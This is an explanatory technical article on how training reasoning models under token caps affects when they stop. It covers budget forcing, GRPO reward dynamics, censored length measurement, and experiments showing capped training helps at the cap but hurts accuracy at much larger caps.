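# Do language models trained to stop within a token budget still stop when the budget changes?

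## What a thinking budget is and how a model stops

A thinking budget is a limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a language model may generate while it works on a problem. Budgets matter most for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer and often solve more problems when they write more, a gain researchers call test-time scaling. Long working is slow and expensive, so developers limit it both in training, where a model makes a very large number of attempts, and in use, where people wait and pay for the answer. A model trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens may later be used with a limit of 64,000. It is not obvious what the model will do with the extra tokens, because in training it may have learned to finish on its own, or the software may simply have cut it off at the limit.

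If a system stops only because a cut-off forces it to, it keeps running when the cut-off is raised, and its operator pays for the extra tokens. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools over many steps, also keeps taking actions.

### Stopping and being stopped

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step, the network processes the prompt and its own output so far, then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Each new token requires another pass through the network, as Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Coupling Tax*, so letting every response run to its end can be slow and expensive.

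This loop has no built-in end. The vocabulary includes a few special tokens that don't stand for words, and when one appears, the software stops generating text or changes what it does next. The model predicts these tokens the same way it predicts any other, so at every step the end token has some probability given the text so far, and training can raise or lower that probability.

Reasoning models use two of these markers. The end-of-thinking token closes the reasoning, after which the model writes its answer, and the end-of-response token closes the answer. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, a 2025 paper on prolonging reasoning, treats the ability to produce the end-of-thinking token as a key property of such models. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in the text format of its open-weight gpt-oss models. Asked for the sum of 2 and 2, the model first writes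 a short reasoning message noting that this is simple arithmetic, and closes it with an end-of-message marker. It then writes the answer in a second message and closes that with a different marker, which makes the software stop generating text. When an agent pauses to use a tool, another marker stops generation until the software returns the result, but the task is not finished.

A model *stops* when it emits the end-of-thinking token or the end-of-response token. It *is stopped* when the software ends generation because the token count has reached a cap. This is usually called truncation. A truncated response can break off anywhere, even in the middle of a calculation. Reasoning and answer usually share one cap, so a response that reaches it while still reasoning contains no final answer.

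Commercial services record whether a model finished its response or was cut off. In *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the value "end_turn" marks a response that the model completed naturally, and "max_tokens" marks one that reached the token limit set in the request. Another value marks a response that filled the context window, the most text the model can handle at once, and developers should treat that as truncation too.

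*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced *budget forcing*, in which software controls the length of a model's reasoning by inserting or suppressing the end-of-thinking token. To shorten the reasoning, the software counts thinking tokens and inserts the end-of-thinking token at the limit, sometimes followed by the words "Final Answer:". The model then gives its best answer based on the reasoning so far. To lengthen the reasoning, the software suppresses the end-of-thinking token when the model would produce it and adds a word such as "Wait" instead. In the paper's example, a model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets two and is about to end its reasoning. The software adds "Wait", and the model rereads the question, counts again and answers three.

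When software ends a model's thinking through budget forcing, the model still closes its answer with an ordinary end-of-response token. A log that records only the final stop reason would therefore list the response as a natural completion. Such runs provide little evidence of whether a model stops thinking by itself.

### How a limit enters training

Much of the training discussed here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The model attempts a task whose answer a program can check, such as a math problem with a known solution. It receives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise.

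GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a common way of turning those rewards into changes in the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. The algorithm samples a group of attempts at the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then makes the tokens of better-than-average attempts more likely and those of worse-than-average attempts less likely. In the usual form, attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets the score

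*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The sign of this score determines whether the update makes the attempt's tokens more or less likely, and its size determines by how much. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that when nearly all attempts in a group earn the same reward, the scores shrink toward zero and the group contributes almost nothing to the update, regardless of how many attempts were wrong.

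The end tokens are part of the attempts, so this kind of training changes their probability too. Trainers also nearly always put a cap on the attempts' length. According to *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026), the usual reason is to limit compute, which can grow with the square of an attempt's length. What the model learns from the cap depends on how the trainers score an attempt that hits it.

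### Three quantities that all go by the name "budget"

The *training cap* is the maximum number of tokens the model may generate per attempt during training. Papers also call it a rollout cap, a context length or the training budget. In the simplest case, nothing in the text mentions the cap, so it influences the model only by cutting off attempts and affecting the rewards they receive.

The *inference cap* is the maximum number of tokens that the serving or testing software lets a trained model generate. Programmers know it as "max_tokens" or "max_new_tokens". Verma (2026) insists in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that it is a setting of the test software, not a property of the model. Changing it does not change the model's weights.

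The *stated budget* is a limit or target written into the text the model reads, whether or not anything enforces it. Unlike a cap, which can only end a response, a stated budget can alter the response from its first sentence by changing the plan, the amount of checking and the level of detail. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026), which deals with choosing a model and a budget for each request, defines the number of tokens a model needs to complete an answer as dependent on the budget in the instruction. Under this definition, a response that finishes under one instruction is no evidence that the model would finish under another.

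All three can have different values in the same experiment. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model with a maximum length of 4,000 tokens and tested it with a maximum of 8,000. Each training prompt also included the sentence "Think for N tokens", with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. Their method, length-controlled policy optimization (LCPO), rewards the model for answering correctly and for using close to N tokens. Whether that model "kept to its budget" could depend on whether "budget" means the 4,000, the 8,000 or N.

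Researchers do not all count the same tokens. Zavidnyi and colleagues count everything the model generates but not the prompt. In *s1*, the budget covers only thinking tokens. A context length, strictly speaking, includes the prompt. Two papers with a "4,000-token budget" may therefore allow somewhat different amounts of reasoning.

A model can be told how long to think without being given a token count. Muennighoff and colleagues distinguish a limit on tokens, a limit on reasoning steps of roughly 100 tokens each, and a general instruction to think for a short or long time. Released models often offer an *effort level*, such as low, medium or high, which is close to the general instruction. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, developers set the level in the message that opens the conversation. With *adaptive thinking*, the model decides for each request whether to think and for how long. When the budget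 is a specific number, researchers can measure *natural compliance*, the share of runs that end within that number when nothing cuts them off.

### What can happen to the limit

Suppose a developer has trained a model under a limit and somebody now uses it under different conditions.

- The limit is *raised* when the inference cap sits above the training cap. If the prompt names a number, that number goes up as well.
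- The limit is *removed* when the software imposes no cap of its own and the prompt sets none. In practice the context window remains, so "no limit" really means a very distant one.
- The limit is *left unstated* when the model had a stated budget in training and now gets a prompt without one. The software may or may not still enforce a cap.
- The stated budget is *false* when the prompt names a number that the software does not enforce.

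During training, the budget stated in the prompt usually matches the limit the software enforces. A false budget separates the two. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained a model with prompts that truthfully gave it a 4,000-token reasoning budget, then tested it with the same sentence in the prompt while the software cut off only at 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. If the response ends near 4,000 tokens, the cut-off cannot be what ended it. A budget can also be false in the other direction, when the prompt states a large budget but the software enforces a small one. A model that paces its reasoning to the stated budget is then cut off before it answers.

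### Three accounts of a model that stayed within its limit

Take a model whose recorded responses in training never ran past 4,000 tokens. At least three different things could explain the record.

**(a) Only the cut-off keeps the model within budget.** The model reasons for as long as it would without a budget, and the software cuts off any reasoning that runs over. Training may have made the model better at mathematics without changing its tendency to stop.

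**(b) It learned a rule about the limit.** The rule might be to wrap up as the text nears 4,000 tokens. The model could follow this rule without being shown a running total, because the network receives information about each token's position. Or the rule might be to wrap up before reaching whatever limit the prompt states. To teach this second rule reliably, training has to vary the limit, because if every prompt said 4,000, both rules would fit the training equally well.

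**(c) Its reasoning became shorter throughout.** The model now takes more direct routes, checks less, or gives up on alternatives sooner, so it seldom gets near 4,000 tokens. It does this by default, without following any rule about a limit.

A hypothetical example shows where these accounts differ. The *starting model*, meaning the model before this training, needs about 20,000 tokens for a hard problem. Developers train it with a cap of 4,000 tokens and state that cap accurately in the prompt. After training, they give it the hard problem four times, changing only the prompt. The software cuts the model off at 64,000 tokens each time, a limit high enough to be effectively no cap.

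| Account | Raised (prompt: 64,000) | Removed (prompt: no limit) | Unstated (prompt: nothing on length) | False (prompt: 4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Only the cut-off held it | About 20,000 tokens | About 20,000 | About 20,000 | About 20,000 |
| (b) Rule tied to a count | Just under 4,000 | Just under 4,000 | Just under 4,000 | Just under 4,000 |
| (b) Rule tied to the number in the prompt | About 20,000 | Probably about 20,000 | Unclear: no number to follow | Just under 4,000 |
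| (c) Shorter reasoning throughout | About 3,000 | About 3,000 | About 3,000 | About 3,000 |

No single column distinguishes all the accounts. The false budget separates account (a) from the rest, because only a model restrained by nothing but the cut-off would continue past the number in its prompt. The raised budget separates a model that follows the stated number from one that follows a fixed count. With the unstated budget, the prediction is unclear for a model that learned to follow a number. It might return to how it behaved before that training or to the lengths it produced most often during it, and the account gives no reason to expect either outcome over the other.

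The second and fourth rows are the hardest to tell apart, since 3,000 and "just under 4,000" would look much alike in an average. Comparing easy and hard problems helps distinguish them. Suppose the starting model finishes an easy problem in 1,500 tokens. A model with a rule about 4,000 tokens should not shorten that response, and its responses to hard problems should bunch just below the limit, with hurried endings. A model whose reasoning has shrunk throughout might finish the easy problem in 600 tokens. Its response lengths should show no bunching, and its response to an unusually hard problem could pass 4,000 tokens without becoming hurried.

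Zavidnyi and colleagues use the name *budget internalization* for a pattern in which a model's length and accuracy level off above the training cap, although the starting model still gains from more tokens. They concede that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model represents the cap or has merely shifted toward shorter responses. More than one explanation can also apply to the same model. It might have learned to give shorter responses to easy problems and still depend on the cut-off for the hardest ones.

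Many models were never given a stated budget. For them, the table has fewer distinct cases, because raising the limit, removing it and leaving it unstated all amount to moving the cut-off, and the rule about a number in the prompt does not apply.

### Why accuracy at the training cap cannot decide between them

Testing a model under the cap it trained with shows whether training helped at that cap, but it shows very little about stopping.

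Nie and colleagues write accuracy under a cap of *b* tokens as a sum of two parts:

accuracy(*b*) = *F*(*b*) · *α*₍finished₎ + (1 − *F*(*b*)) · *α*₍truncated₎

Here *F*(*b*) is the share of responses that finish within *b* tokens, and the two *α* terms are the accuracies of finished and truncated responses. Different combinations of these three values can give the same overall accuracy.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that three models each attempt 100 problems under a cap of 4,000 tokens. The first, which fits account (a), finishes 60 problems and gets 54 right, but is cut off on the other 40, which score nothing. The second, which follows a rule tied to a count, gets the same 54 right, but breaks off the other 40 just before the limit and guesses wrongly on all of them. The third, which fits account (c), finishes all 100 with short reasoning and gets 54 right. Each model scores 54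 percent. If the cap is raised to 64,000, the first model can finish its remaining 40 problems, and if it gets 30 of them right, its score rises to 84 percent while the other two stay at 54.

The truncation rate, the share of responses that hit the cap, would have distinguished the first model, at 40 percent, from the other two, both at zero. It would not have distinguished those two from each other, which is one reason to ask for accuracy and response length at several caps, as Zavidnyi and colleagues recommend.

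### Why length needs room

Measuring length under a tight cap brings a trouble of its own. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, describe it in the language of survival statistics. A response has a natural length *T*, the number of tokens it would take to finish, and the software imposes a cap *C*. The record shows only the smaller of the two:

recorded length = min(*T*, *C*)

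A response that reaches the cap is right-censored, meaning we know it would have been longer but not how much longer, or whether its answer would have been right. Three responses with natural lengths of 2,000, 9,000 and 30,000 tokens average about 13,700. Under a cap of 4,000, their recorded lengths are 2,000, 4,000 and 4,000, which average about 3,300, so a model that has learned nothing about stopping appears to give short responses. Dropping the truncated responses biases the average further, lowering it to 2,000.

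Statistical methods can make some use of censored records, as Jiang and colleagues' model does, but their predictions only cover token budgets up to the cap in the data. The only way to find out whether a model trained at 4,000 tokens would have stopped at 5,000 or at 50,000 is to run it with a higher cap.

Verma gives a workable procedure, which is to raise the cap on a trial set of problems until truncation is close to zero and the score stops changing, then report the cap, the spread of lengths, the share of responses that reached the cap and the conditions under which the software stops. In a study of stopping, the cap must also be high enough for the starting model to finish its responses. Their lengths are the only guide to how long responses would have run without the training. If a nearby cap cuts them short too, the comparison will hide much of the difference between the two models.

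## What the reward teaches when there is a limit

The RLVR reward has no term for length, but a token cap during training changes which attempts earn the reward, and so affects how long the model's responses become.

### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a math problem under a training cap of 4,000 tokens. Three reach the right answer in about 1,000 tokens, and three end in wrong answers. The other two are on course for the right answer but would need 6,000 tokens. The software cuts them off before they give an answer, so they earn zero, like the wrong ones.

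The eight rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.375 and their standard deviation is 0.484, so GRPO gives each long attempt a score of (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, both long attempts would have finished. Five rewards would then be 1, the mean would be 0.625, and the standard deviation would be the same, so each long attempt would score (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77.

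| Attempts | Reward, 4,000 cap | Score | Reward, 8,000 cap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct and short | 1 | +1.29 | 1 | +0.77 |
| 2 correct if they can finish | 0 | −0.77 | 1 | +0.77 |
| 3 wrong | 0 | −0.77 | 0 | −1.29 |

The first 4,000 tokens of a long attempt are the same in both cases. Training makes that reasoning less likely under the tighter cap and more likely under the looser one. It also reinforces the short correct attempts more strongly under the tighter cap, because fewer attempts succeed.

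Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, call truncation the simplest length penalty. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the same general formula for truncation and explicit length penalties. Under truncation, a response gets the ordinary reward up to a target length and a fixed value, here zero, beyond it. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used training system, warns that sound reasoning can lose reward solely for its length, which may confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid.

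One remedy in that paper is to mask truncated attempts, which means leaving them out of the update. In the example, masking would remove the −0.77 from the two long attempts. It would not give them the +0.77 they would have received if they had finished, so every success the model learns from would still be short. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tried a mask and dropped it after finding that penalizing truncated attempts saved tokens without holding back later training.

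The example also suggests that training shortens attempts mainly by favouring solutions that finish early. The short correct attempts contain end tokens where the reasoning was complete, and training reinforces those directly. A truncated attempt contains no end token. Lowering the probability of its tokens raises the probability of the alternatives, but each alternative gains roughly in proportion to the probability it already had, and the end token usually has very little in the middle of a calculation. To learn to wrap up at 3,900 tokens, the model would first have to do so by chance in some attempts and get the answer right.

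### Where the pressure stops

The plain reward does not depend on length below the cap, so a correct answer after 1,500 tokens earns as much as one after 3,900. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi et al., 2025) shows this formally. It models each token as an action, including one that ends the response, and the expected reward then equals the probability of a correct answer within the cap.

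To add a preference for shorter answers, they multiply the reward by a discount factor slightly below 1 for every reasoning token. With a factor of 0.9999, the shorter answer would keep about 0.86 of its reward and the longer one about 0.68. They prove that if the factor is close enough to 1, the best policy (rule for choosing tokens) has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies that accurate, the shortest successful responses.

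Even without a discount, the model has some incentive to keep its reasoning well below the cap, because lengths vary from one attempt to the next. A style of reasoning that averages 3,500 tokens will sometimes run past 4,000, so an equally accurate style that averages 2,000 earns more. This incentive fades once overruns become rare. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* that a model trained under a generous cap has no incentive to be succinct, so under a smaller cap it may fail to finish problems it could have solved. If training instead rewards using the fewest tokens, the model may commit to an answer too early on a hard problem.

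The pressure also disappears when every attempt exceeds the cap, because all the rewards are then zero and GRPO has no differences to learn from. *SIRI* (2025) states that for the pressure to exist, a group must contain a correct response under the cap and at least one response over it. When Liu and colleagues began training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, nearly half of the prompts earned zero on all 16 attempts, mainly because all 16 were too long.

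Their results also complicate the idea that the cap acts as a simple threshold. In a run with a 4,000-token cap, average length settled at about 2,000 tokens, far shorter than the cap required. They attribute this to easy prompts dominating the later stages of training. When they discarded prompts whose attempts all earned the same reward, length fell at first and then climbed back toward the cap. The same cap can therefore lead to quite different response lengths, depending on which problems the model is rewarded for solving.

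One would expect this kind of training to lower the truncation rate. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses hit a 3,072-token cap at the start, and the share fell as training went on. This is evidence against the idea that only the cut-off was limiting the length of responses, although a model that got better at the problems might also finish sooner.

### What the model can take into account

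A token cap cannot change the model's next-token probabilities unless it appears in the prompt or the text so far. If a developer raises a hidden cap from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, a response that would have ended at 2,300 tokens still ends at 2,300. Only the responses that the old cap cut off can turn out differently, so expected accuracy can rise by no more than their share of the total. If the old cap cut off 5 percent of responses, raising it can add at most 5 percentage points.

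The model can still adapt to a single hidden cap. No response in training earned a reward past token 4,000, so the model could learn to hurry near that point. But it cannot learn to hurry under one cap and continue under another when the text is identical in both cases. *Contextualize Me* (2022) proves a general version of this for two settings of the same task. One policy is optimal in both settings unless the best action differs in some state, in which case no policy that cannot observe the setting is optimal in both. A half-finished solution at token 3,900 is such a state, because guessing is best if the cut-off is 100 tokens away and continuing is best if it is 60,000 away. Varying a hidden cap during training would therefore teach the model a compromise between the caps.

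Stating the budget in the prompt removes this obstacle, provided that the number varies during training. The model can then learn to adjust its length to the number, but training constrains this behavior only over the range of budgets it covered. *L1* used budgets from 100 to 4,000 tokens. A model trained on that range could learn to use as many tokens as the prompt allows, or to do the same but never exceed 4,000. Both rules earn the same reward on every training prompt, but they produce different lengths when the prompt allows 16,000. What the model does at 16,000 depends on how neural networks extrapolate, which the reward does not determine.

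Similarly, if every training prompt stated a budget, the reward never applied to responses to prompts without one. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so the training will probably affect responses to prompts without a budget too, but the objective does not determine how much. A trainer who cares about this case can leave the budget out of some training prompts.

We can more confidently expect a model trained with true budgets to follow a false one, because it has no way to tell that the number is false.

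### Two kinds of time limit

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem with simulated robots and simple games, where training episodes commonly end after a set number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a limit that is part of the task from one added only for convenience in training.

When the limit belongs to the task, they argue, the agent needs the remaining time as an input. In their smallest example, the agent starts at position A, where waiting earns nothing. Jumping to position B earns 1, but the agent then can't leave and loses 1 at every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last possible moment, which an agent can learn if it receives the remaining time. Without that input, it can't tell one moment at A from another, and the best it can do is never jump. They add that if the limit never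 varies, elapsed time is enough, and the agent could measure that itself. A language model under a fixed hidden cap is roughly in this position, because it can track how much it has written but not how much is left once the cap changes.

When the limit is only a convenience, the remedy is to treat the cut-off as an interruption. Many algorithms maintain an estimate, *v*(*s*), of the reward still to come from each state *s*. Pardo and colleagues keep using that estimate when time runs out. After a step that earns reward *r* and leads to state *s*′, the target for learning is

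*r*, if the task itself ended there;
*r* + *γ* · *v*(*s*′), in all other cases, including a timeout.

Here *γ* is a discount factor. The usual mistake is to apply the first line to timeouts, which trains the agent as though nothing could follow a timeout.

When a simulated one-legged robot received the remaining time as an input in 300-step episodes, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, and it would have fallen had the simulation continued. When the limit was treated as an interruption instead, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

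Trainers usually cap reasoning only to save compute, but standard GRPO treats the cap as part of the task, because a response that reaches it gets the same zero reward as a failure. GRPO has no estimate of future reward to add when a response is cut off. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) comes closer to adding one. It builds on an older algorithm that does keep such estimates and extends them to partly generated responses, mainly to speed up training.

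The remedy would probably not work as well for reasoning as for hopping. Pardo and colleagues note that it depends on reliable predictions and enough exploration. A robot's thousandth hop is much like its tenth, so short episodes cover most of what it will meet. But by the 30,000th token of a proof, a model trained under a 4,000-token cap may be in a situation it never reached in training.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

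Other researchers have worked out how one policy can serve many budgets. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions under a limit, the agent maximizes expected reward while keeping expected cost below a budget. According to Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, the model's main drawback is that the budget must be chosen before training and can't be changed afterwards.

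In a *budgeted* Markov decision process, the budget is an input to the policy. The state *s* becomes a pair (*s*, *β*), where *β* is the remaining budget, and the policy has to solve the constrained problem for every *β* in an interval. At each step, the policy chooses an action and the budget for the next step. Carrara and colleagues draw the starting budget uniformly from the interval during exploration, so that the agent practises with small and large budgets. They tested the method on a spoken dialogue system and simulated driving, where the budget limited risk.

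The constraint in this framework applies to the average. An average budget of 4,000 tokens would permit a 10,000-token response if others were short enough, whereas a hard cap of 4,000 would not. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), a later version of the idea, points out that in some states every available action would exceed the budget, so the policy may be undefined. The equivalent for a reasoning model is a stated budget too small for the problem, and a trainer has to decide separately whether the model should, for example, guess or decline. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) extended the framework to language-model agents in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* by writing the total and remaining budget into the text at every turn.

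### How much a given cap teaches

Two theoretical papers from 2026 address the size of the training cap. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compare it with the difficulty of the problem. Their central quantity is the relative budget,

*ξ* = *H* / E[*T*],

where *H* is the cap and E[*T*] is the average number of tokens the model needs to reach its first correct solution. A cap of 4,000 gives *ξ* = 4 on a problem that takes 1,000 tokens on average, and *ξ* = 0.2 on one that takes 20,000.

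The theory covers problems that the starting model can solve in finite average time. It assumes that the spread of solution times grows in step with their average, and that unusually quick solutions are not vanishingly rare. It predicts three regimes, depending on *ξ*. When *ξ* is far below 1, successes are so rare that the number of attempts needed for learning grows sharply. Learning is most efficient when *ξ* is around 1. When *ξ* is large, learning remains stable but each round adds less. In experiments with small models on math problems, the learning signal was negligible when *ξ* was below about 0.8, and the best range was 1.5 to 2.0.

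Another theorem assumes that solution times follow a gamma distribution, a common model for waiting times. Under repeated training, *ξ* grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds if the number of attempts per round grows with the square of *ξ*. Because *H* is fixed, this means the average time to a solution falls. If *ξ* goes from 1 to 4 under a 4,000-token cap, for example, the average falls from 4,000 tokens to 1,000. Raising the cap would then help little on such problems.

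The reward in the theory already favours speed, so this result does not prove that capped training by itself shortens reasoning. A solution found at token *T* earns *H* − *T* + 1, where *H* is the cap. With a cap of 4,000, a solution earns 3,001 at token 1,000 and only 101 at token 3,900. The ordinary reward would be 1 in both cases, and the paper leaves that setting as an open problem. The theory also does not directly describe when a model stops, because *T* is the token at which a correct solution first appears. A model may find the answer at token 1,000 and go on checking it until token 5,000.

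### What a tight cap may select

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, ask how the length allowed in training affects the method a model learns. They treat reasoning as a computation repeated *k* times, where *k* stands for the training-time token budget. Their main theorem splits what the model learns into a structured part, which carries over to new kinds of problem, and a shortcut part, which fits the training problems only. It assumes that the structured part does about equally well on both kinds of problem, that the shortcut cannot make up for the structured part's errors on new ones, and that training penalizes shortcuts without penalizing structure too heavily. Then

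error on training-type problems ≤ *δ*ₖ
*C*₁ · *ε*ₖ ≤ error on new kinds of problem ≤ *C*₂ · (*ε*ₖ + *ρ*ₖ)

Here *δ*ₖ is the lowest penalized error that a shortcut alone can reach on the training problems, *ε*ₖ is the lowest error that structure alone can reach on them, and *ρ*ₖ is the penalty on that structured solution. *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. If shortcuts work well even at small *k*, error on familiar problems is low from the start, while error on unfamiliar ones falls only as fast as *ε*ₖ. In the paper's numerical example, error on familiar problems stays below 0.006 throughout, while error on unfamiliar ones is at least 0.81 with one step and at most 0.056 with eight or more.

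The theorem covers changes to the length allowed in training, not a model trained at one length and tested at another. It does suggest why a higher cap at inference might not help, because a model that learned a shortcut under a tight cap would still have it. The paper does not claim that this always happens, and says that some shortcuts may survive longer training because nothing penalizes them enough. Its experiments belong with the other tests of raised caps.

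### Predictions for the experiments

- After training under a hidden cap, the gain from raising it should depend on how many responses still hit the old one. If the truncation rate stays near the starting model's, the cut-off was doing most of the work. If it falls close to zero, a higher cap can add almost nothing.
- Shortening should be weak on training problems that nearly always fit under the cap, and also on problems where every attempt runs over. It should be strongest where groups mix short successes with truncated attempts.
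- Masking truncated attempts should reduce the shortening without eliminating it. Letting those attempts give an answer, and rewarding the correct ones, should remove much more of it.
- With truthful stated budgets that vary in training, response length should follow the number inside the trained range, even when the number is false. Outside that range, and for prompts with no budget at all, the objective makes no firm prediction.
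- If a tight cap has taught the model a shortcut, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problem should stay low even after the inference cap goes up.

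## Raising the limit on models trained under a fixed cap

Researchers can find out what a model has learned from a hidden cap by training it under the cap, raising the cap, and comparing the trained model with the starting model. Zavidnyi and colleagues did this with three small reasoning models: Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B. They trained each with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition-style math problems, using caps of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens for Qwen and 1,000 and 2,000 for the other two. They chose caps tight enough that the starting models usually ran out of tokens on hard problems.

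The test used 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US math contest for strong high-school students. Each model answered every problem three times, and the researchers scored the responses at several caps, up to 64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for the other models.

### Ahead at the cap, behind above it

Each cell gives the starting model's figure, then the trained model's, averaged over three training runs.

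| Model and training cap | Accuracy at the training cap | Accuracy at the largest cap | Mean tokens at the largest cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4,000 | 1.1% → 35.9% | 78.3% → 48.1% | 27,300 → 5,000 |
| Qwen, 8,000 | 7.8% → 50.2% | 78.3% → 53.7% | 27,300 → 6,200 |
| Gemma, 1,000 | 0.0% → 10.9% | 41.1% → 16.3% | 6,900 → 1,100 |
| Gemma, 2,000 | 1.1% → 15.9% | 41.1% → 20.6% | 6,900 → 1,900 |
| Nemotron, 1,000 | 3.3% → 26.7% | 59.4% → 34.1% | 6,100 → 1,000 |
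| Nemotron, 2,000 | 23.3% → 35.9% | 59.4% → 46.3% | 6,100 → 2,000 |

After training with a 4,000-token cap, Qwen gained 34.8 points at that cap but lost 30.2 points at 64,000 tokens. All 18 training runs showed the same reversal, whether the researchers tested the checkpoint with the best validation score or the last one.

The loss appears only at quite large caps, so a developer who raised the cap modestly would not notice it. At 16,000 tokens, the Qwen model trained under a 4,000-token cap still outscored its starting model, 48 percent to 39. At 32,000, it still scored 48 percent, but its starting model scored 66.

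Part of the gain at the training cap comes from finishing responses. With 4,000 tokens, the starting Qwen model hit the cap on nearly every AIME response. To see how much finishing alone could explain, the researchers applied budget forcing when this model ran out of tokens. That raised its accuracy from 0.6 to 9.4 percent, well short of the trained model's 35.9 percent, so training must also have taught Qwen to reach correct answers in fewer tokens.

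The trained models did not always stop within their training caps, though. Qwen averaged 5,000 tokens after training under a cap of 4,000. Doubling the test cap from 4,000 to 8,000 raised its mean recorded length by about 1,200 tokens. Each response could add at most about 4,000, so at least about 30 percent of responses ran past the old cap. (The paper's table of truncation rates gives 22 percent, which is too low to fit these lengths and may describe a different checkpoint.) The extra length improved accuracy, which rose from 35.9 percent at a test cap of 4,000 tokens to 47.6 percent at 16,000, then hardly changed. The cut-off still prevented the model from solving some problems, but far less often than before training.

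The pattern does not depend on training with math problems. Zavidnyi and colleagues repeated the experiment, training on 15,000 automatically generated puzzles of 104 types and again testing on AIME. Qwen gained 31.1 points at its 4,000-token cap and lost 25.0 at 64,000. Nemotron gained only 0.6 points at its 2,000-token cap and still lost 10.6 at 16,000, so a model can lose points at a higher limit even when training barely helps at the cap.

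### Science and coding questions

The math-trained models lost much less on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and on LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems with hidden tests. At 64,000 tokens, the Qwen model trained at 8,000 trailed its starting model by 2.2 points on science and 1.0 on coding. Its mean length fell from 11,150 tokens to 4,560 on science and from 38,320 to 8,310 on coding. For most users, the shorter outputs would be worth the lower scores. The Qwen model trained at 4,000 tokens lost about 9 points on each. At its two training caps, Nemotron beat its starting model by 1.0 and 4.0 points on science but trailed it by 9.0 and 4.2 on coding.

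The researchers suggest that these tasks often need less extended reasoning, so some of the starting models' extra tokens were wasted. Results from budget forcing partly support this. Forcing the starting Qwen model to answer at 4,000 tokens raised its score on science questions from 4.0 to 60.3 percent, close to the 67.2 percent of the model trained at that cap. Most of what training added on these questions, unlike on AIME, was the ability to finish in time.

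Nemotron's coding results, which the paper gives little attention, suggest that whatever the model had learned about finishing contest problems in about 1,000 tokens, it had not learned to finish every task within that length. After math training under a 1,000-token cap, it solved 21 percent of the coding problems with 1,000 tokens and 43 percent with 64,000. At 16,000 tokens, 29 percent of its responses were still unfinished, compared with 36 percent for the starting model.

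### Which part of the training matters

To look for the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time, always using Qwen and a cap of 8,000 tokens. They sampled 16 responses to each AIME problem. The starting model scored 9.2 percent at 8,000 tokens and 78.8 percent at 64,000, and the table shows how many percentage points above or below it each trained model scored.

| Training | At 8,000 tokens | At 64,000 tokens |
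|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO on DeepScaleR | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| Harder problems (Nemotron-RL-Math-v2) | +34.2 | −24.2 |
| Truncated attempts masked | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Extra penalty near the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Truncated attempts made to answer | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Different length normalization | +39.3 | −23.1 |
| Weak anchoring to the starting model | +37.9 | −22.5 |
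| Strong anchoring to the starting model | +23.2 | −8.6 |
| Supervised, naturally short responses | −1.4 | +4.3 |
| Supervised, artificially cut responses | +9.3 | −38.4 |

Each row comes from a single training run, and most of the accuracies have 95 percent intervals of roughly 10 points either way, so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

**Problem difficulty.** GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. The starting Qwen model exceeded 8,000 tokens in 24 percent of its responses on GSM8K, 79 percent on DeepScaleR and 99 percent on Nemotron-RL-Math-v2. The loss at 64,000 tokens was small with GSM8K and large, and about equal, with the other two.

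The large loss on the hardest set is a little surprising, because the objective should cause only weak shortening where every attempt runs over. But 1 percent of attempts did finish. If the risk of truncation were equal across problems, about 8 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one finished response, which is two or three groups per training step of 32 problems. These few finished responses were apparently enough to start the shift toward shorter ones, after which more attempts would finish and the signal would grow.

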